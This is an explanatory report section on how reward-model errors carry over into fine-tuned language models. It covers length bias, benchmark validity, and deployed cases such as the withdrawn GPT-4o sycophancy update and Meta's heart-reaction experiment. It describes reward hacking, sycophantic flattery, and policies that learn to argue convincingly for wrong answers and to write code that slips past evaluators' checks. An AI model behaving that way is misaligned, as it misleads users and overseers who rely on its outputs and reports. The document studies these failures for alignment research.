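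### What a divergence penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers usually try to limit overoptimisation by penalising the policy for drifting from the reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with this penalty had about the same gold score at any given divergence as runs without it, but a higher proxy score. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the training would. That is still useful to a developer who knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

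Kwa and colleagues have argued that the penalty may fail altogether if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. For example, suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². One answer in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. If a policy writes such answers 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference policy, its average reward rises by about 10 points or more, but its divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.14. If it instead writes answers overrated by a million points 0.1 per cent of the time, its average reward rises by about 1,000 points and the divergence is at most 0.03.

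A policy can therefore gain any amount of reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. The quality of its answers hardly changes, since nearly all of them are the same as before. Penalising divergence more heavily doesn't help, because the policy can exploit the errors that raise reward most with almost no divergence.

With normally distributed errors this can't happen. The inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' limit applies to errors as well as to quality, so if the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, raising the average error by 10 points requires a divergence of at least 50.

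At high divergence, Gao and colleagues' proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, as they would with a normal distribution. A heavy tail like the one in the example would have made the best-of-N scores rise much faster. This is reassuring evidence against such a tail among answers that turn up within 60,000 samples, but we can infer little from it about stranger text.

A low average error is no guarantee either, a problem studied by Fluri and colleagues (2025). A reward model might be exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by 10 points. Its average error is a thousandth of a point, and only about one random pair in 5,000 contains such an answer, so it would pass almost any accuracy test. Yet if all other answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives an overrated answer 69 per cent of the time.

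More data of the same kind may not fix this if the comparisons barely cover some answers, as in the cases Zhu and colleagues describe. The fitted rewards for those answers can be too high by chance, but lowering those rewards when choosing the policy can avoid the problem.

### Length

Length was the first stylistic feature that researchers tracked in detail from reward model to policy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to questions, Stack contains pairs of technical answers ranked by votes on a website, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write one good reply and one bad one.

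One study examined how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. It grouped answers from before and after training by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. It also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
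| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the initial model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the initial model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight initial answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The 2 per cent attributed to other changes is a rough figure, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few from before and after training were close enough in length to compare. In a run with three times the divergence penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the figure was 15 per cent. Stack looks better partly because its initial answers were already close to the maximum length.

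The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, according to language models simulating human judges. These judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the policies trained for length wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and won more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the divergence penalty ruled out easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, so the policy added description instead. The penalty can therefore protect quality, although it can't correct the reward. When they removed it, the win rate fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD.

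The learned reward models were sensitive to length, with correlations between length and reward of 0.55 to 0.72, although the labels favoured longer answers only slightly. But by the covariance rule, policies could grow wordier even under a reward model that valued only information. The strongest evidence of an error is that little else improved on WebGPT. These results date from 2023, and developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from reward models. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a change to the reward model's training loss made a policy's answers 40 per cent shorter while raising its win rate by 7 per cent.

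### Sycophancy

Optimisation should make agreement with a mistaken user more common under the same conditions as any other feature. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user either stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models.

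Answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They then divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had received the higher reward, and applied best-of-N selection to a language model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less so where it favoured correction. Some match was to be expected, because the same reward model scored the first set of answers and selected the second. But the first set came from a different language model, which had been instructed which side to take, so the reward gap did carry over to answers written without such instructions.

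Whether optimisation increases sycophancy overall depends on the balance between these groups of prompts and on how the policy behaved beforehand. A corresponding model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the supervised model. This is the direction Shapira and colleagues expected, but it is a single comparison.

Average reward is a reliable guide to which behaviour will become more common only while optimisation is weak. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 90 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10 per cent, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3 points. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 45 per cent of the time with β = 2, but 85 per cent of the time with β = 0.5, because the exponential formula gives the few charming answers an enormous weight. A test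 of a lightly trained policy could therefore show it becoming more honest and miss the flattery that stronger optimisation would produce.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the reward gap to the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create the gap, and its direction depends on the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer. They suspect that the gap is larger when people judge answers to their own prompts, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to choose the answer that confirms it. They did not test this, but developers could by having independent labellers judge the same pairs.

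### Answers that convince people without being right

In the gold-model experiments, the gold model still gives a low score to an answer that exploits the proxy. If the reward model has learned the errors people make when judging answers, the policy may instead learn to write answers that people also overrate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this by comparing human approval of answers with their correctness before and after fine-tuning.

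One task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy against two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and one from general Chatbot Arena votes. For the other task, programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote a few simple tests of their own.

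They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid bonuses for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten. None knew whether an output came from before or after fine-tuning.

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming, simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval by evaluators | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
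| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in approval of wrong outputs | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after fine-tuning, to make the comparison fair. On these, evaluators became much more likely to accept the wrong output, often with high confidence. The fine-tuned policies had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to argue consistently for false conclusions. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

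The three-minute time limit matters a great deal, because reading 5,000 tokens in that time means reading well over 1,000 words a minute. The readers must therefore have relied heavily on the policy's own argument. Even before fine-tuning, they were wrong 43 and 41 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Readers given an hour would surely catch more errors. But labellers often work under time pressure, and a developer who relied on verdicts like these would have concluded that the policies had improved.

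The programming result also has a different cause from the two question-answering results. It came from a weak check that the researchers chose, consisting of two simple tests, rather than from an error that a reward model learned from pairwise choices. It shows that optimising against a shallow check can produce work that also passes people's shallow checks. The question-answering results are the relevant ones for systematic errors in reward models, and the effect appeared there even with ordinary preference votes that nobody had designed to reward persuasion.

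### Errors that do not spread

Some errors measured in a reward model do not appear in the policy trained against it. In a control run for *Reward Bias Substitution*, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated the run with four random seeds. The policy's expressed confidence and its accuracy on factual questions stayed at the initial model's levels. Confidence rose and accuracy on open-ended questions fell only when the researchers added a length penalty.

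This is striking because the reward model appears to be the one that nearly always scored a direct answer above a hedged one in Fein and colleagues' tests. With β = 0.02, as in this run, even a 1-point bonus would multiply the odds of confident answers by about exp(50) at the exact optimum. Training clearly stopped far short of that. The initial policy may also have hedged so rarely that optimisation had little variation to work on, or hedging may lower the reward less in long answers than in multiple-choice ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that an error found in a matched-pair test does not always change the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

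Shapira and colleagues' formula gives a similar result for sycophancy. If a policy knows the right answer and gives it almost every time, whatever the user suggests, p × (1 − p) is close to zero, and moderate optimisation will hardly change its behaviour even if the reward favours agreement. The same reward error will increase sycophancy more in a policy that wavers between the right answer and the user's suggestion, because p × (1 − p) is larger.

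The two errors in Wang and colleagues' search may also differ in how often the policy makes them before fine-tuning. Suppose the policy puts redundant spaces in one answer in 100,000. A bonus of 0.91 points would raise that to about one in 1,000 at β = 0.2, which users would hardly notice. If the same policy invents plausible details in 10 per cent of its answers, the bonus of 2.52 points would raise that share to 94 per cent even at β = 0.5. Both starting frequencies are guesses, but a sample of the policy's answers would be enough to measure them.

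An error's rarity gives less protection when the policy can find the error other than by chance. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about reward-model biases, and it went on to exploit biases that it had not been rewarded for exploiting during training. A policy with that kind of information can deliberately write answers that the reward model overrates.

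## Benchmark scores compared with training results

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare candidates on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers already labeled as better or worse. A benchmark can only reveal errors that its answers test for, and a higher score is useful only if training against the higher-scoring model produces a better policy.

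### What each benchmark can detect

*RewardBench* (2024) established the usual format for reward model benchmarks. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the reward model must score the chosen answer higher. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object that such benchmarks often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style.

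*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets each correct answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50 to 25 per cent. Leading models on the first RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the second. About 70 per cent of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. The six domains are factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u) and ties. In the ties domain, a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. The score depends on whether every correct answer beats every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Unlike ordinary pairs of one right and one wrong answer, this domain can therefore detect an arbitrary preference for red over green.

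Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. They compared how different reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain the result. Fein and colleagues' correlations didn't control for answer quality in this way. The benchmark uses answers from 20 language models to keep this preference from distorting the scores.

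RM-Bench varies style separately from correctness. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect answer, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect answer is more elaborate. One reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the incorrect sentence scored 4.66. The detailed chat answers are about ten times as long as the short ones, so some hard comparisons pair a single correct sentence with a full answer that contains a factual error.

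In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) combined two kinds of test in Preference Proxy Evaluations. One contains 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model. Comparing a reward model with the votes can reveal where it departs from the voters' taste, but not where the voters are wrong. Their summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just scores longer answers higher. It matched 59.8 per cent of votes on the harder prompts, slightly more than Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model, but picked the correct answer only 46 per cent of the time on the checkable questions, and 31 per cent on programming.

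| Test | Date of scores | Leading reward model | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 25% |
| RM-Bench, all comparisons | October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 50% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, votes on harder prompts | 2024 | Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 50% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | 2024 | Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 50% |

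Newer reward models may score higher than these. The RewardBench 2 score gives its six domains equal weight. If every prompt counted equally, the same results would average 88.7 per cent, which probably explains why Fein and colleagues report a top score of 89.

### Whether higher scores lead to better policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used simulated preferences to test the link between benchmark scores and training results. They trained ten reward models on the same dataset, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each, and optimised a policy against each model. They treated each reward model in turn as the truth and calculated how much of the possible improvement the other policies had achieved. If training on the true reward raises its average from 2 to 4, and training on another reward model raises that average to 3.5, the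 second policy has achieved 75 per cent of the possible gain.

More accurate reward models tended to produce better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Under PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate reward model had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by its rank) of 0.52, about what it would be if that policy always came second. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-N, but at only 0.15 under PPO.

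Reversing labels at random mostly creates random errors. Real reward models also differ in their systematic errors, so accuracy may predict their results less well than it did here.

Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each one to rate 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the highest-rated answer became the chosen answer and another became the rejected one. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine datasets with DPO, and visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

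After 12,190 votes, the best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap at which the better one would win about 56 per cent of the time. The untrained Llama scored 1178. Four of the nine policies, including one trained with the reward model that ranked first on RM-Bench, scored slightly below it, though within the margin of error.

Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse training results. All nine had scored well, so this doesn't mean that low scorers would do better. Accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes was the best single predictor, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the final scores. With only nine models, this is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.95, and comparing many metrics and categories made it more likely that one would correlate strongly by chance. The benchmark and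 the final evaluation also used voters from the same website, so a reward model that gave high scores to the styles these voters preferred would do well on both.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared four reward models by using each to train a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Two of the reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, and two on a mixture of datasets.

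| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-N | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, but all four policies improved on a starting average of 56.8 and finished within 1.2 points of one another. These small differences are better evidence that a 19-point lead on RewardBench had little effect than that higher accuracy makes policies worse. PPO used prompts from UltraFeedback, which may have favoured the reward models trained only on that dataset.

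Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and PPO results, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The 0.55 correlation comes from only four reward models and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), though they call it strong in their abstract.

Reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different training results. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models with comparable benchmark results. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that such weaknesses matter more to the training result than RewardBench scores do.

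### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

Malik and colleagues compared the two uses of a reward model directly. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model from AllenAI that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. These five runs show the pattern:

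| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The last two columns cover different sets of tasks.)

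The first two reward models had the same data and training settings but started from different models. The one built on Llama Instruct was better on the benchmark and in best-of-16, yet PPO against it barely improved the policy. A second reward model built on Llama Instruct with the same data gave a similar result, and the gap remained when the researchers weakened the divergence penalty. Tulu and Llama Instruct were trained from the same Llama base model, so even differences in later training can matter. Unfamiliar prompts had a smaller effect. Reward models trained only on Skywork's data did worse when PPO used Tulu's prompts.

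Reward models whose base model and prompts matched the policy's all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They do not establish why a mismatch is so harmful.

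### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. The further an answer's reward is above the average for the policy's answers, the more training raises that answer's probability. If the answers all earn nearly the same reward, training changes the policy very little. Reward variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between the rewards of the policy's own answers and their mean.

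Suppose a policy gives a correct answer half the time and a wrong one half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the three answers on the same scale from −1 to 1:

| Answer | Share of policy's answers | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 50% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | −1 | −1 |

Both reward models rank all three pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 100 per cent, but the second uses most of its range to separate gibberish from the other answers. The reward variance is 0.25 under the first model and 0.0025 under the second. Without a divergence penalty, each small training step shifts the odds of the correct answer in proportion to the reward gap between the two common answers, so training with the second model takes ten times as long to reach any given level of correctness. A penalty with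 β = 0.2 also limits how often the optimal policy answers correctly, to 99 per cent of the time under the first model and 62 per cent under the second.

A less accurate reward model can even train a policy faster. If a third model scored the correct answer 1, the wrong answer −1 and gibberish 0, it would misrank one pair in three by placing gibberish above the wrong answer, but it would train this policy twice as fast as the first model. The error would do no harm unless the policy started writing gibberish.

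Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum grows tenfold. They also prove two results for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, and which of two reward models works better can depend on the initial policy.

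In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model was trained against six reward models, with a seventh used as the true reward. One of the six was a copy of the true reward with the gaps between its scores compressed. This copy was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative figure is partly due to the compressed copy, which was designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy correlated with the improvement more strongly than either did alone, at 0.94.

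For the first couple of training passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under learned reward models, and could fall. Reward variance therefore helps predict how fast a policy will change, while accuracy affects whether the change improves the true reward. In another experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own reward most, but didn't raise the true reward most because the model was inaccurate.

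Low variance might explain why the Llama-based reward models failed in Malik and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers did not measure it. A developer could multiply the scores to widen the gaps between them, but this would also magnify any errors in the scores for the policy's answers. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, which helps explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

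### What pairwise accuracy is good for

Pairwise accuracy is a reasonable way to choose a reward model for best-of-N if the benchmark resembles the intended task. For reinforcement learning, it is mainly useful for ruling out bad candidates. In Malik and colleagues' runs, the three reward models that scored below 45 per cent produced clearly worse policies than higher-scoring models with the same base and prompts. Above about 50 per cent, further gains in accuracy made no visible difference.

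An average can also conceal opposite errors. Two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested have almost the same overall accuracy on RM-Bench:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The first reward model strongly favours long, formatted answers, and the second somewhat favours plain ones. Optimising a policy against each model would probably push its style in opposite directions.

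Accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally, although some mistakes barely affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights mistakes by the harm they do to reinforcement learning. The weighted scores usually predict a policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the final votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

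The Skywork model at the top of RewardBench 2 scored 84.6 per cent on factuality. It appears to be the same reward model in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found a bonus of 2.52 points for invented details. Both results can be true because the factuality score covers only the kinds of mistake in the benchmark's rejected answers. To detect the bonus with a benchmark, a developer would need to include pairs in which only the wrong answer has invented details and report accuracy on those pairs separately, as RM-Bench does for style.

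## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies test their language models on benchmarks and with real users before release, but a faulty reward can still go undetected. Outsiders usually see only that a product behaves oddly, though in a few cases the developer has published an account that traces the behaviour to training. The best-known case is GPT-4o, a model used in the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because the updated version flattered users.

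### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

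Before release, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of other users, also seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned with tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

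The A/B test was weak evidence for that decision. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then makes the model look better in the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

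OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over personality, reliability or deception problems even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to its expert testers, and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality because one default could not suit the 500 million people who used it each week.

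### How much OpenAI attributes to the rewards

The two posts differ on the cause. In the earlier one, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the later one, its "early assessment" was that several changes may have contributed in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. It did not estimate how much each change contributed.

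Adding a new signal can have this effect even when the old one has no fault. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while a reward based on thumbs ratings scores it 2 points above. With the primary reward alone and β = 0.2, the optimal policy divides the odds of flattery by 148. If the thumbs reward gets 40 per cent of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher than the frank one (0.6 × −1 + 0.4 × 2), and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7.

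The case is only indirect evidence about reward models trained on preference pairs, because a thumbs-up is a binary rating of a single answer, which the user need not compare with any other. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned these ratings into a reward, or whether it trained the primary signal on people's pairwise choices. If it did, the model trained on pairs had been restraining the flattery.

The withdrawal shows that a reward-related failure can pass a major developer's checks and reach a very large number of people. How much of the failure came from the added reward based on users' thumbs ratings is unknown, because OpenAI has not published the reward models, their training data or a comparison run without that reward.

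### A live comparison at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and about one message in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million single replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model three times, changing only the weight on this reward. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' preference pairs, scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

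| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | 0.72% | none (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28 per cent increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 37. Replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. At the highest weight, the model sometimes included a goodbye in every reply, even when the user had typed only gibberish. Replies from both versions trained for hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions.

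The farewells arose because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. In a preference pair, both answers reply to the same message, so the stage of the conversation can't explain why one wins, but it can affect whether a single reply gets a heart. The reward model's input included up to ten earlier turns, so it could in principle have learned when a goodbye was premature, but Han and colleagues found that it often scored farewells highly. It also penalized justified refusals, as Chatbot Arena voters do.

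Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Although the model predicted hearts very well for ordinary replies, the policy trained with it still developed a bad habit. The runs differed only in the weight on the Love reward, so that reward very probably caused the habit, though with one run per weight some of the difference could be chance.

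### Why users' approval is a problematic label

The GPT-4o case raises the question of whether people approve of being told they are right when they aren't. Labels in existing preference datasets favour agreement only slightly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined personal advice, where flattery is harder to check than in factual questions. *Science* published an expanded version in March 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

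Researchers first measured how often eleven language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, endorsed what a user had done. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the models did so 49 per cent more often than people. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over two sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of cases and the models in about 87 per cent, more than twice as often. The other set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers chose them that way, so a relative increase cannot be calculated. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these posts on average. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less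 likely to apologize*, Gemini did so in 18 per cent and Qwen in 79 per cent.

The figures for general advice include only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. The median model did so in 885 of its answers to 3,027 questions. When Cheng and colleagues counted the remaining answers in several other ways, the models still endorsed users much more often than people did.

In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, participants who received agreement were more convinced that they were right than those who did not, by 2.0 points in the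 imagined disputes and 1.0 in the real ones. They were also 28 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends in the imagined disputes and 10 per cent less willing in the real ones.

They nevertheless rated the agreeable version about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Users of the two versions mentioned objectivity about equally often when they described the AI, so they apparently did not notice the flattery.

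Each participant saw only one version, so "preference" here means higher ratings from a separate group, which is closer to thumbs-up/thumbs-down data than to a pairwise choice. The confidence interval for the live experiment implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points within each group. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable version would be higher than one of the critical version about 59 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on comparisons with that result would score the agreeable version 0.37 points higher, and at β = 0.2 the optimal policy would multiply the odds of agreement by about six. People who saw both replies side by side might choose differently.

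The experiments probably exaggerate the appeal of flattery over good advice, because they compared flattery with an assistant told to find the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would dislike such a judgment even from a friend who was right. In the live experiment, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, so agreeing with the user was not always a mistake. The imagined disputes are better evidence here, because Reddit readers had judged the writer to be at fault in all of them.

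A reward model that learned from such ratings to favour agreement would be correct according to the recorded labels, even though OpenAI's published guidelines discourage sycophancy. It is unknown whether users would keep their preference on reflection. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may shift once people can see the flattery. Researchers could test this by explaining the experiment to participants and then asking them to rate the assistant again.

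OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this may not solve the problem either if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people return. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants were more willing to return to the flattering assistant. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts were also more likely to be active a week later.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million user conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values or take over personal decisions. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential for such harm. In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The topics or the people who choose to leave ratings could explain part of this, and some users may want to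 be told what to do.

The team also tested a reward model, which it calls a preference model, on invented prompts. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for harm. This result links users' approval to a reward model's scores more directly than either of OpenAI's posts does, but the team did not trace any of the deployed Claude's behaviour to this model.

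### Goblins

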